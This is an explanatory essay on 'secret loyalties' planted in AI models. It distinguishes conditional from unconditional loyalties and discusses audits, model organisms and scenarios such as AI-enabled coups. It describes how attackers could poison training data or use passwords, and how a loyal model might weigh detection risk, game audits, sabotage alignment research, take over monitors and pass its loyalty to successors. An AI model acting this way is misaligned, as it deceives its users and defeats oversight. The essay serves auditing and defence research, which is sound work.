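# Conditional and Unconditional Secret Loyalties in AI Models, and Why Auditors May Not Know What Activates Them

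## What a secret loyalty is and how AI models are audited

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately planted in an AI model, to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. For example, a hospital group might use an AI purchasing assistant to compare bids for surgical gloves and recommend one. Most of its recommendations are sound, but when two bids are close, it tends to favour one supplier, giving reasons that a human buyer might also have given, such as delivery record, packaging or a clearer warranty. An employee of the company that built the assistant arranged this without the hospital group's knowledge. Any single recommendation would survive a review, but the supplier wins more often than it should.

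*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, makes explicit that someone must also have caused the loyalty intentionally.

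A secret loyalty is planted on purpose. Training can also leave a model with aims that nobody chose, possibly including devotion to a particular person. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed reward that leaves a model loyal to its developer's chief executive, and suggests that something similar may lie behind Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views. An accidental loyalty and a planted one could look the same from the outside, but an attacker has to get access to the model somewhere, which tends to leave traces in logs, data and records of changes. An attacker with a career and a reputation to lose may also be deterred. However, unlike a training process, an attacker can study the defenders' tests in advance.

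The principal may be a person, an organisation or a role. A model loyal to whoever is president of the United States would presumably serve the next president too, while a model loyal to one particular president would continue to serve that person after they left office.

Non-disclosure matters because developers write preferences into their models openly. Some publish a model spec, a document that describes how a model is supposed to behave. Customers, journalists and regulators could read and object to a spec that told the model to favour the developer's own products. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such overt loyalties. Loyalty itself is not wrong, and a purchasing assistant is supposed to bargain hard for the hospital group. *Loyal Agents* (2026) is about training AI agents to protect a declared principal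 when the other side could exploit information the agents reveal, while remaining useful to that principal.

### The report on AI-enabled coups

Concern about secret loyalties took shape in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025). The report examines how one person or a very small group might seize control of a state with the help of AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Its argument starts from the old observation that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Replacing them with AI systems removes that check. Leaders might then insist on systems that are openly loyal to them, or keep the most capable systems for their own use. Even if a society managed to forbid open loyalty, AI systems could still be secretly loyal.

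Davidson and colleagues compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve one institution while working for somebody else. In the scenario that worried them most, AI systems do the research at an AI company, so its head no longer depends on human researchers. The head directs those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the armed forces buy autonomous robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries could also plant a loyalty, but Davidson and colleagues are more concerned about company leaders.

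All this was a forecast. In 2025 the three authors thought that the deception researchers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and that it was very difficult to slip a loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. They also did not claim that hiding a loyalty must always be easier than finding one. They worried partly that auditors might have weaker AI than the company under audit, or might not get to see the model's internals and training data. They recommended that developers audit for secret loyalties by examining the models, the training data and the training code.

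Some readers of the report wanted to test the idea. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* recounts that the report appeared while the organisation was looking for a problem to work on. A year later, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) described the first models that researchers had deliberately given a narrow loyalty of this sort.

### Backdoors, biases and shared values

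A backdoor is a hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour that someone trains into a model. For example, a certain phrase might cause the model to write faulty code. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that an attacker creating an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. To create a secret loyalty, the attacker instead gives the model a general goal, to advance X's interests, and the model works out how to serve that goal in each situation. The model therefore needs some representation of who X is and what X wants, and some ability to recognise opportunities. Kwon concedes that the distinction can blur, since a model might first write out the goal as text and then act on that text.

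Researchers define secret loyalties differently. Suppose the purchasing assistant favours the supplier only when a certain phrase appears in the tender documents, and always in the same way. Davidson and colleagues would not have called this a secret loyalty. They reserved the term for systems that pursue their true controller's interests reliably and flexibly, and excluded those with a few pre-selected abnormal behaviours. Lamerton and Roger instead place backdoors, narrow secret loyalties and full secret loyalties on one spectrum. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues go furthest in including narrow cases, with a definition that covers loyalties of any activation breadth (how wide a range of situations can trigger the loyalty) and any action breadth (how freely the model chooses its means). The purchasing assistant has a secret loyalty under this definition because the behaviour triggered by the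 phrase serves an undisclosed principal.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, keep closer to the older usage. They rank three ways of subverting a model by sophistication. Systematic ideological bias ranks lowest because it shows up consistently, so an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. Backdoors are harder to find because they can lie dormant throughout an evaluation. Secret loyalties rank highest, and Banerjee and Aarne apply the term only to models that scheme for the attacker without needing a specific trigger. They think backdoors and secret loyalties differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the method of attack may be identical. A claim that secret loyalties are feasible, or still some way off, can therefore mean different things depending on which usage the writer follows.

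A model may also serve someone's interests by coincidence. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a principal who cares about animal welfare. One model promotes animal welfare for its own sake, and the principal happens to benefit. Another promotes it because the principal wants it. Only the second is loyal, and the two would differ if the principal lost interest in animals, because the loyal model would drop the cause. As long as the principal's interests stay the same, the models' behaviour may not show which one is loyal.

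### The forms a loyalty may take

The same essay lists three ways a loyalty might show up. In the most obvious one, the model promotes the principal's interests. It estimates what the principal wants and acts on that estimate, even at the expense of other people or its other goals. The purchasing assistant that tips close decisions towards one supplier is an example.

A model may also obey the principal more readily than it obeys others, which the essay calls differential corrigibility. For example, the assistant might treat every supplier alike but hand over competitors' confidential bids when a request seems to come from the favoured supplier's sales director. It might recognise the principal by a password or by other clues. Without such a request, there may be nothing to observe.

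The third form is an inflated opinion of the principal. The assistant flatters the supplier, rates its products higher than the evidence warrants, or trusts its claims about delivery times when it would check anyone else's. This need not involve any plan, but it could still be worth a lot of money to the supplier, and a hospital manager might mistake it for ordinary error.

### How developers train a model, and where someone could tamper with it

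A modern AI model is a very large network of numbers, called weights. Developers don't write its behaviour out as instructions but train the network, adjusting the weights until it produces the sort of output they want. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the public internet, and in doing so picks up language, facts and considerable skill. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. Developers train it further, or fine-tune it, on smaller sets of example conversations, and they reward answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from refinement at this stage.

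Attackers can tamper with a model during both pre-training and post-training. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an outsider can tamper with pre-training by placing material in public sources that a developer is likely to collect. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. But the outsider has little control over the result, because the developer may filter the material out or never select it. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, who can be far more precise. Someone with enough access could also swap the finished weights for another set, so Banerjee and Aarne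 want developers to sign each saved version of a model and verify where it came from.

Tampering is hard to detect afterwards because it leaves no suspicious line of code for a security tool to flag. What the model learned from the planted data is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else it learned.

### Alignment audits

In an alignment audit, auditors investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended aims. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes three approaches: searching the training data for material that could explain a suspicious behaviour, interacting with the model to draw out a hidden aim, and examining the model's internal workings.

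In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. The auditor can ask questions, set up situations that might reveal a hidden aim, or write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Anyone with access to a chat window can do some of this. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. One white-box tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into components that a person can often label, such as "AI regulation" or "competitive programming". Developers have white-box access to their own models, but outsiders have it only if the developer grants it or has published the weights.

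Testing how well an audit works requires models whose secrets are already known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 of them, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. The researchers trained all the models to resist confessing, then had an AI investigator question each one and make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. Adding the most effective tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%.

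The investigator had two advantages in the tests behind those figures, since it knew there was something to find and had ten attempts at naming it. But it was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, and a stronger one might do better.

It is also unclear how closely any model organism resembles a model that a real attacker has tampered with. Sheshadri and colleagues note that theirs came from narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the network, so the flaw may be easier to find than one that arose more diffusely. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a bias that can make the flaw harder to find. Of two organisms that each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, one was so damaged by its training that it repeated itself when asked an ordinary question. Across 19 organisms, the logit lens, a tool that translates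 activations into words, tended to reveal the planted behaviour more readily in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The sample is small, and a correlation does not establish the cause. But if damage hides the flaw from some tools, an audit of a clumsily made organism will understate how well those tools could work on an intact model, and an attacker whose model has to satisfy paying customers has a strong reason to keep it intact.

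## The difference between conditional and unconditional loyalties

A conditional loyalty affects a model's behaviour only when a condition the attacker chose in advance is met. An unconditional loyalty is present in every conversation, and the model judges for itself when acting on it is worthwhile. Either kind can go months without affecting the model's behaviour, so the two are easy to confuse.

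### Conditional loyalties

Lamerton and Roger give the most exact definition of a conditional loyalty, which they call a narrow secret loyalty. A tampered model has a narrow loyalty to a principal A if its outputs are measurably more likely to favour A than those of an untampered version of the same model, but only when an activation condition c is present. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the untampered model's answer to an input x favours A, and let p₁(x) be the same probability for the tampered model. Then p₁(x) > p₀(x) only if x satisfies c.

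Lamerton and Roger also require that someone installed the loyalty before the model went into use, that the model does not reveal it, and that the loyalty does harm when active. The harm requirement makes their definition narrower than that of Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues.

The comparison with an untampered model matters because ordinary models favour people and firms too. The hospital group's purchasing assistant may often recommend the largest glove manufacturer because its gloves are cheap and arrive on time. It is loyal only to the extent that it recommends the manufacturer more often than an untampered assistant would. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a practical version of this comparison to 13 of the AuditBench model organisms, including the one loyal to Russia. To pass, an organism had to show its documented behaviour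 on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than the untampered model did, by more than 20 percentage points even at the low end of the statistical uncertainty. Only seven of the 13 passed, so a planted disposition can evidently be hard to see in a model's behaviour even when researchers know which prompts should trigger it.

Under this definition, c is necessary but need not be sufficient. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, A was a particular politician, and c was evidence that the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if the user acted on them. In about 70% of conversations where c was present, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where c was absent, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

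A model can learn a looser condition than the attacker intended. Lamerton and Roger trained a fourth model for comparison, and it kept to its condition less strictly than the others. It encouraged the user in 22% of the conversations that lacked the condition. It also did so in 19% of those about the wrong politician, although they think the true figure is nearer 13% because their automated judge over-counted. The errors were concentrated on politicians whose politics resembled A's, so the model may have learned a loyalty to a category of politician instead of to A.

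### Unconditional loyalties

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a model whose own judgment takes the place of the condition. The model looks for openings to help the principal and judges whether acting would be prudent given the risk of detection. In a simple version of this judgment, the model acts when g > r × L, where g is what the principal gains if the model acts, r is the chance that somebody notices, and L is what the principal loses if they do.

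Suppose a glove contract is worth £20,000 to the favoured supplier, and the hospital group would bar the supplier from future tenders, at a cost of £500,000, if it discovered the arrangement. When two bids are close, a reviewer has perhaps a 1% chance of noticing a slanted recommendation. The expected loss is £5,000, so the assistant recommends the favoured supplier. When a rival's bid is plainly better, the chance rises to 30% and the expected loss to £150,000, so the assistant recommends the rival. But if the contract runs for five years and is worth £400,000 to the favoured supplier, the gain exceeds the expected loss, so the assistant recommends the favoured supplier even when the rival's bid is plainly better.

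A real model would not need to do this arithmetic. A rough sense of what is valuable and what is dangerous would produce much the same pattern, with more mistakes.

A's gain is less clear-cut than a sum in pounds suggests. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists questions that a loyal model would have to settle. Should it obey the principal's instructions or promote the principal's values? If the principal believes something false, should it act on that belief or on the truth? If the principal changes, should it serve the person they were when they arranged the loyalty or the person they have become? An attacker who plants an unconditional loyalty leaves the model to settle these questions and to decide when to act.

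### Who fixes the condition

The inequality g > r × L is itself a condition, since the assistant favours the supplier when the inequality holds and behaves normally otherwise. One might therefore conclude that every loyalty is conditional.

Whether a loyalty is conditional does not depend on how often the model acts on it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a model that is always scanning for opportunities to advance its principal's interests. Banerjee expects that such a model would usually do best to behave well for a long time and wait until it had real leverage, so its developer might retire it before it ever acted. A model with a conditional loyalty triggered by a common word, however, could act on it hundreds of times a day.

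The two kinds of loyalty differ in who sets the condition for acting. With a conditional loyalty, the attacker fixes c before the model goes into use, and nothing the model later learns about A's prospects changes it. With an unconditional loyalty, the attacker fixes only the goal, and the model works out when to act from its current beliefs. If the hospital group announces that an outside accountant will review every recommendation, r goes up and the unconditionally loyal assistant becomes more cautious without being retrained. An assistant with a fixed response to a phrase in the tender documents will keep responding to it despite the review.

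"Unconditional" therefore means that the model always has the loyalty. Whether it acts on the loyalty still depends on circumstances, just as someone can want a new job all year but apply for only one.

The condition in Lamerton and Roger's experiment complicates this, because recognising it already takes some judgement about the politician's interests. The model must tell whether the user's extreme views would benefit the politician if the user acted on them. The loyalty is still conditional, because the attacker confined that judgement to one kind of conversation. A model that had learned the intended condition would ignore a much better opportunity to help the politician if a moderate user offered it.

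### Why a finite set of tests cannot separate the two

Suppose an auditor gives the purchasing assistant 1,000 different tenders and finds that it unfairly favoured the supplier in 40 of them. An unconditional loyalty could explain this if the model estimated that the gain outweighed the risk in those 40 cases and no others. A conditional loyalty could also explain it if its condition, c, is a feature that the 40 tenders share and the other 960 lack. Such a feature always exists, because c can be a list of the 40 tenders if nothing more natural fits. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the same argument applies to their probabilities. The argument holds for any finite number of tenders, so testing a million would not help.

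An unconditional loyalty can also look conditional to an auditor, who sees the assistant's recommendations but not its estimates of gain and risk. For any pattern of recommendations that a conditional loyalty produces, some set of estimates would lead an unconditionally loyal model to produce the same pattern.

Many of these explanations are implausible. Hardly anyone would train a model to respond to 40 listed tenders, and a model would need very odd beliefs to think that favouring the supplier was safe only when a document contained a certain misspelling. Auditors can dismiss such explanations for that reason, but the outputs do not rule them out.

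The auditor can learn more by varying the stakes and the risk while keeping everything else the same. One pair of tenders could have the same suppliers, prices and wording, but one contract would run for a month and the other for five years. In another pair, a committee will check one recommendation and nobody will check the other. An assistant that responds to a phrase should treat both tenders in each pair alike. An assistant that weighs gain against risk should choose the favoured supplier more often when the contract is longer or the recommendation goes unchecked. The auditor can also hold the stakes and risk steady while rewording the documents, changing their layout or translating them. This should make little difference to an assistant that weighs gain against risk, but it may switch the loyalty on or off in one that responds to a phrase.

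In practice, the two kinds of loyalty are harder to tell apart, because an auditor cannot change the stakes without changing some of the text. The attacker might have chosen the phrase "five years" as the condition. To address this, the auditor can convey high stakes in many ways, such as a larger quantity, an exclusive contract, or an option to renew that appears only in an annex. If the assistant responds to all of them, a fixed condition can still explain the results, but it has to become longer and stranger with each new variation. This is evidence of an unconditional loyalty, but not proof. The comparison may also show no difference, because a model that detects signs of a test may treat acting on its loyalty as too risky in every version.

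The comparison is still largely hypothetical. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* notes that work on secret loyalties has focused on narrow activation, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the broader kinds.

### Activation breadth and action breadth

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues place secret loyalties on a plane with two axes. According to Forethought's summary, activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger the attacker defines to "continuous, model-assessed context". Action breadth runs from a single action specified beforehand to actions the model selects using its own judgement. The purchasing assistant can illustrate each corner of the plane, with activation breadth running from left to right and action breadth from bottom to top.

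In the bottom-left case, a certain phrase in the tender documents makes the assistant add a fixed sentence praising the supplier. This is an ordinary backdoor whose output happens to favour someone. Lamerton and Roger trained a roughly similar model to compare with their main ones. By the end of training, it declared its love for the principal every time a user complained of being fed up with the sunset.

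At the top left, the same phrase makes the assistant work for the supplier by whatever means it thinks best. It might reveal a rival's price, draft selection criteria that only the supplier can satisfy, or advise the hospital to postpone the tender until the supplier's new factory opens. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that such a model, once activated by a password, reasons towards its principal's goals just as an unconditionally loyal model does.

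The assistant at the bottom right needs no trigger phrase, but all it can do is raise the supplier's quality score by a point. For every tender, it decides whether the extra point would matter and whether anybody would notice. Banerjee's example for this corner is a model that abandons its normal refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal. That counts as an unconditional loyalty only if the model also considers the risk of being noticed. If it drops its refusals for every task that helps the principal, however closely people are watching, it is following a very broad rule set by the attacker.

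The assistant at the top right looks for opportunities in everything it does and chooses its own means. Banerjee calls this type "action-unlimited" and describes it as willing to take any action that it thinks is unlikely enough to lead to discovery. That description may be too strong. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a loyal model inherits some of its principal's scruples, because doing something the principal would condemn serves them poorly. For example, an assistant loyal to a glove manufacturer with ordinary morals would slant a report but would not endanger patients.

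Only the upper half of the plane requires the model to reason about its principal's interests, as *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* argues. A model with one fixed action can carry it out without knowing who benefits.

The horizontal axis combines two things that usually, but not always, go together: how many situations the loyalty can affect, and whether the attacker or the model decides when it does. An attacker could make "any question about buying something" the condition. The loyalty would then affect nearly everything the purchasing assistant does, but it would still be conditional. If the hospital group also used the assistant to schedule nurses' shifts, it would do so impartially. Unconditional loyalties lie at the right-hand edge of the plane, and conditional ones can come close to it.

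### Other names for the two kinds

Researchers do not yet share one set of terms. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson sorts loyalties by whether they need a password. Banerjee sorts them by whether they are active continuously or only under some condition. Lamerton and Roger contrast narrow loyalties with secret loyalties in general.

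| Name | Who uses it | When the loyalty can act | What the model does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password secret loyalty | Forethought | After a password | Pursues a hidden goal | Conditional |
| Non-password secret loyalty | Forethought | At any time, by the model's own judgement | Pursues a hidden goal | Unconditional |
| Conditionally active | Banerjee | In a situation of a certain kind | Chooses its own means | Conditional |
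| Continuously active, action-limited | Banerjee | At any time | A limited kind of action | Usually unconditional |
| Continuously active, action-unlimited | Banerjee | At any time | Chooses its own means | Unconditional |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Lamerton and Roger | Under a private condition | Favours the principal in a limited way | Conditional |

Davidson's two terms, password loyalty and non-password loyalty, do not cover every case. He defines a non-password loyalty as one that the model pursues all the time, so a loyalty that responds to a topic or a date fits neither term.

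"Narrow" poses a different problem because it can describe when a loyalty activates, what the model then does, or both. Lamerton and Roger's paper labels its diagram as a spectrum of how general the harmful behaviour is, but the caption explains the spectrum by how many circumstances trigger the behaviour. A model at the top left of the plane, with a single trigger and complete freedom of action, has no obvious place on that spectrum.

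Writers are least consistent in how they use "secret loyalty" on its own. In a post about their paper, Lamerton and Roger describe secret loyalties as backdoors that occasionally serve a principal when "a pre-specified activation condition is present". Read literally, this excludes unconditional loyalties, whereas Banerjee and Aarne exclude conditional ones by ruling out specific triggers.

### Passwords

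A secret password seems to be the simplest example of an activation condition. The attacker picks a string of characters, and the loyalty has no effect until that string appears. Someone with enough access could put the string in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation, and the loyalty would then always be active. It would still be conditional, because deleting the string would switch it off.

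But a password can also serve as proof of identity. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a loyal model will need some way to recognise its principal, so that it can learn what the principal currently wants and tell the principal's instructions from other people's. A password is the simplest method, but the model could instead test whether a user knows something only the principal would know, or recognise the principal's style of writing. A model that uses a password this way may be unconditionally loyal from the start and need the password only to identify who is speaking. Telling the two kinds of loyalty apart would require seeing what the model does for the principal when nobody has given the password. If the purchasing assistant quietly helps the supplier anyway, the password does not activate the loyalty.

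A model that obeys anyone who gives the password is harder to classify. Developers call a model helpful-only if it follows instructions without the usual refusals, and an attacker might plant a password that puts a model into that state. In the October 2025 post *Secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee explicitly said that this was not a secret loyalty, since the model has no lasting, concealed preference for a particular actor. In May 2026, Banerjee listed it as "a related example" beside conditionally active loyalties. Forethought's note includes this attack among the three that most concern Davidson, although he considers it much less worrying than the other two.

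The earlier exclusion seems right as a matter of definition. If the favoured supplier's password leaked to a competitor, a helpful-only purchasing assistant would work for the competitor just as readily, while an assistant loyal to the supplier would have reason to refuse once it realised who was asking. But there is no practical difference as long as only one person knows the password, which may be why Banerjee later moved the case closer.

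### Topics, users and places

An attacker can also choose a subject as the condition. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* describes an attacker who wants Claude to behave normally on 99% of queries but subtly favour Pyongyang's view in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. This loyalty is conditional, even though the model needs some understanding to recognise the subject. The loyalty might spread beyond its condition, so that the model came to support authoritarian governments in general. Banerjee sees little evidence that this would hinder attackers much, and cites Lamerton and Roger's results. Lamerton and Roger's three main models support this view, but their looser comparison model suggests that attackers cannot count on such precision.

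A loyalty confined to one topic is easy to mistake for an unconditional one, because a principal's interests tend to cluster around certain topics. AuditBench's pro-Russian organism favours Russia in policy analysis. An unconditionally loyal model would do much the same, since Russia's interests arise most often there. An auditor could distinguish the two by giving the model a good opportunity to help Russia in another kind of task, such as reviewing a contract for a Russian exporter, where a loyalty tied to policy analysis would have no effect.

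The condition can be the type of user, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, or the place where the model is running. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional coding assistant that introduces security flaws only when it sees signs of American software, such as local conventions for writing comments. They also describe a condition that requires two things together, such as an American setting and the name of a particular company. All of these loyalties are conditional, however many parts the condition has, because the attacker chooses the condition beforehand.

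### Dates and the right moment

A fixed date, such as "from 1 January 2028", is an activation condition, but "when the time is ripe" is not, because somebody has to decide what counts as ripe. *Secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until the time is ripe for a coup, and in that case the model itself decides. With either loyalty, an observer would see the model behave well for a long time and then change. If an auditor could change the date the model sees without changing its opportunities, they would expect only a model with the date-bound loyalty to behave differently.

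### "Only when working on AI research"

Banerjee's example of a conditionally active loyalty is a model that recognises when it is doing AI alignment research, sabotages the work, and makes sure that the next model inherits its loyalty. The label is correct only if the restriction to alignment research came from the attacker.

However, an unconditionally loyal model might confine itself to the same work. Banerjee argues that passing the loyalty on to a successor is such a model's best move, and it would find the chance to do so in research on AI systems. Two models could therefore behave identically in the laboratory and everywhere else, one because its attacker restricted it and the other because nothing else had yet seemed worth the risk. If an equally valuable and equally safe opportunity arose in, say, a government ministry, only the unconditionally loyal model would take it.

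### "Only when unobserved"

A loyalty that activates only when no one is watching is the conditional kind closest to an unconditional loyalty. An unconditionally loyal model weighs the risk of detection against what its principal stands to gain, and this condition covers the risk. It also relies on the model's judgement, because the model has to work out whether anyone is watching. But the model is still following a rule set by the attacker, which doesn't take the principal's gain into account.

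Two unusual cases show the difference. In the first, nobody is watching, but the supplier would gain only a few pounds from selling a box of gloves. An assistant that follows the rule helps the supplier anyway, while one that weighs gain against risk may decide that the sale isn't worth even a tiny chance of discovery. In the second, a committee is watching, but a ten-year contract is at stake and the decision is close enough for a slanted recommendation to pass as an honest one. The assistant that follows the rule stays honest, but the one that weighs gain against risk might well favour the supplier.

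### Learned associations and goals

The discussion so far has assumed that a model that has learned to respond to a condition differs from one that pursues a goal. A sceptic could object that a neural network has no separate compartment for goals, only weights that turn inputs into outputs. On this view, if someone trained in associations covering enough situations, the model would serve A as flexibly as if it were trying to. Kwon's concession that a model might write out its goal as text and then act on that text supports this objection. Banerjee and Aarne's view that the method of attack may be identical in both cases also supports it, since an attacker trying to plant a condition in a capable model might end up giving it a goal.

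A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gave the example of a model told that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, and that any unexpected mention of bluebells is a message from its handler. The model would not need to be taught about the party, its aims or how a secret loyalist behaves, because it has already read about them. The commenter called this a conditional change of persona and thought it would be easy to train into a model. The example does not fit neatly into either category, because the attacker has chosen bluebells as the signal but the model must decide whether a mention of them is unexpected and what to do about it.

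Kwon replied that knowing how a loyalist behaves is different from being disposed to behave like one, and that the disposition is harder to instil. Playing a well-known character on cue also falls well short of reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf. Both treated the amount of training required as something to determine by experiment.

The objection shows that there is no sharp boundary between the two loyalties, but they still differ in how far a model's behaviour tracks changes in gain and risk that the attacker never anticipated. Suppose the hospital group starts publishing all its tenders online, where rival suppliers can check them, and the attacker had not foreseen this. If the assistant carries on as before, it is behaving like a conditionally loyal model, whatever is going on inside it. If it becomes careful about gloves and starts steering the hospital's unpublished catering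 contracts to the supplier's sister company, it is behaving like an unconditionally loyal one. If it only becomes careful about gloves, it is somewhere in between.

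## What each kind requires of the attacker and what harm it could do

A conditional loyalty has no effect until its activation condition arises, so an attacker who has planted one must either bring the condition about or wait for it. An unconditional loyalty requires neither, but it works only in a model that can judge for itself when to act.

### Getting the trigger to the model

If the trigger is a password, someone has to put it where the model will read it. The favoured glove supplier could do this easily, because suppliers write the bids that the purchasing assistant reads. A principal with no ordinary reason to send the model anything would find it harder. In the fictional attack on American software that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Chinese intelligence can use a passphrase only because it already has people inside tens to hundreds of Western companies and government agencies who can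 slip the phrase into files. The passphrase lets the attacker choose the targets and the moment, but each of those people could be caught, and the loyalty has no effect anywhere they cannot reach.

If a situation triggers the loyalty, nobody has to deliver a trigger to the model. A coding assistant whose loyalty is triggered by signs of American software would act on it in every American company that used the assistant. But the attacker gives up control over the timing and has to guess how often the situation will come up. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a very common situation may also come up in the developer's own tests. If the situation is very rare, it may not occur before the developer retires the model.

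An unconditional loyalty relies on the model, rather than the attacker, to notice openings, weigh the risk and choose an action. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness (a grasp of what they are and where they are running) to scheme for an attacker, though they expected this to change soon. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour in response. Judging the risk of detection would partly depend on this ability, but it does not show that a model can also judge what a principal stands to gain.

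### What a single disloyal model could do

A loyalty with a fixed trigger and a fixed action can do great damage if enough people use the model. In Banerjee and Aarne's story, set in late 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. A compromised coding assistant, which never needs to form a plan, adds security flaws at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and Chinese intelligence uses the flaws to break into financial, industrial and military systems. The developer discovers the tampering nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so companies have to rewrite years of work.

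A model that chooses its own means could do other kinds of harm, partly because its principal is an ally. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a model loyal to a chief executive can suggest moves that only a chief executive can make. It does not have to acquire money or authority for itself, and other models may share its loyalty. A loyal model also has little reason to bring about human extinction, because its principal has to stay alive and usually wants their family, associates and legacy to survive too. The main danger is that it helps its principal take power.

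### Passing the loyalty to later models

Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. In his scenario for an unconditional loyalty, the attacker has to intervene only once, at the start. A loyal model then does nearly all of a company's research and tampers with the development of its successors so that they serve the same principal. Eventually all the company's most capable systems have the loyalty, and they seize power.

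The password version needs an insider to put the password into the company's code or a system prompt while the model is in use. Copies of the model that read the password pass it to the copies they work with. Once most copies are working for the principal, they tamper with the next model. They could give it an unconditional loyalty instead of a conditional one.

Davidson also considers a password that only removes a model's refusals. The insider has to supply the aim by telling the unlocked model to help plant a loyalty in future models. The insider might also use the same password to take over the AI monitors that would otherwise report the attack. Davidson suspects this route may be much harder to defend against than the other two.

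Many conditional loyalties could never spread this way. A model that favours a glove supplier only when it reads tender documents will do nothing for that supplier when it is used in a research laboratory, even if it is helping to train its own replacement.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that an attacker who hopes to benefit when AI systems hold real power will almost always need the loyalty to spread to later models, because the model compromised today will probably be out of use by then. Kwon sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because a loyal model can favour its principal in many small ways but can pass the loyalty on only by influencing how developers build, train or instruct a successor. Defenders can monitor those few points, provided that the monitoring models are not disloyal themselves.

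Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of models inherits the flaws of the models that built it and is more capable than the last. They mostly discuss aims that nobody planted, but a planted loyalty could be passed on in the same way. The loyalty would also have to survive the developer's later training. Banerjee argues that this requires a model that resists changes to its values, which is a further demand on the attacker.

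### How hard it is to plant a general loyalty

Kwon expects a general loyalty to take considerably more training data than a simple backdoor. In one experiment Kwon cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Those models only had to link a pattern to an output, whereas a loyal model has to pursue a goal in situations its training never covered.

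The commenter who proposed the bluebell signal thought this far too pessimistic. A model's training data covers the principal, and also covers advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who push an agenda while trying to look neutral. The commenter expected that a fairly small amount of further training could tie this behaviour to a cue for any reasonably well-known principal. As evidence, the commenter cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only when a request asked for a certain format. Their training data included harmless biographical details but never his name, and the model still inferred who he was. An obscure principal, such as the commenter's example of an invented pipefitters' union, might take more effort. A regional glove supplier might be almost as unfamiliar.

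Kwon accepted that models have this knowledge but maintained that a model can have it without pursuing the goal. For example, a model might be trained only on examples in which it gives unusually full help to users who say they want to assist the Chinese Communist Party. Kwon doubted that the model would conclude from these that it was the party's secret agent, and then act as one while writing code for an American military drone programme. The bluebell example also used a written instruction that stated the goal outright, whereas someone who tampers with training data has to get the model to adopt the goal from examples.

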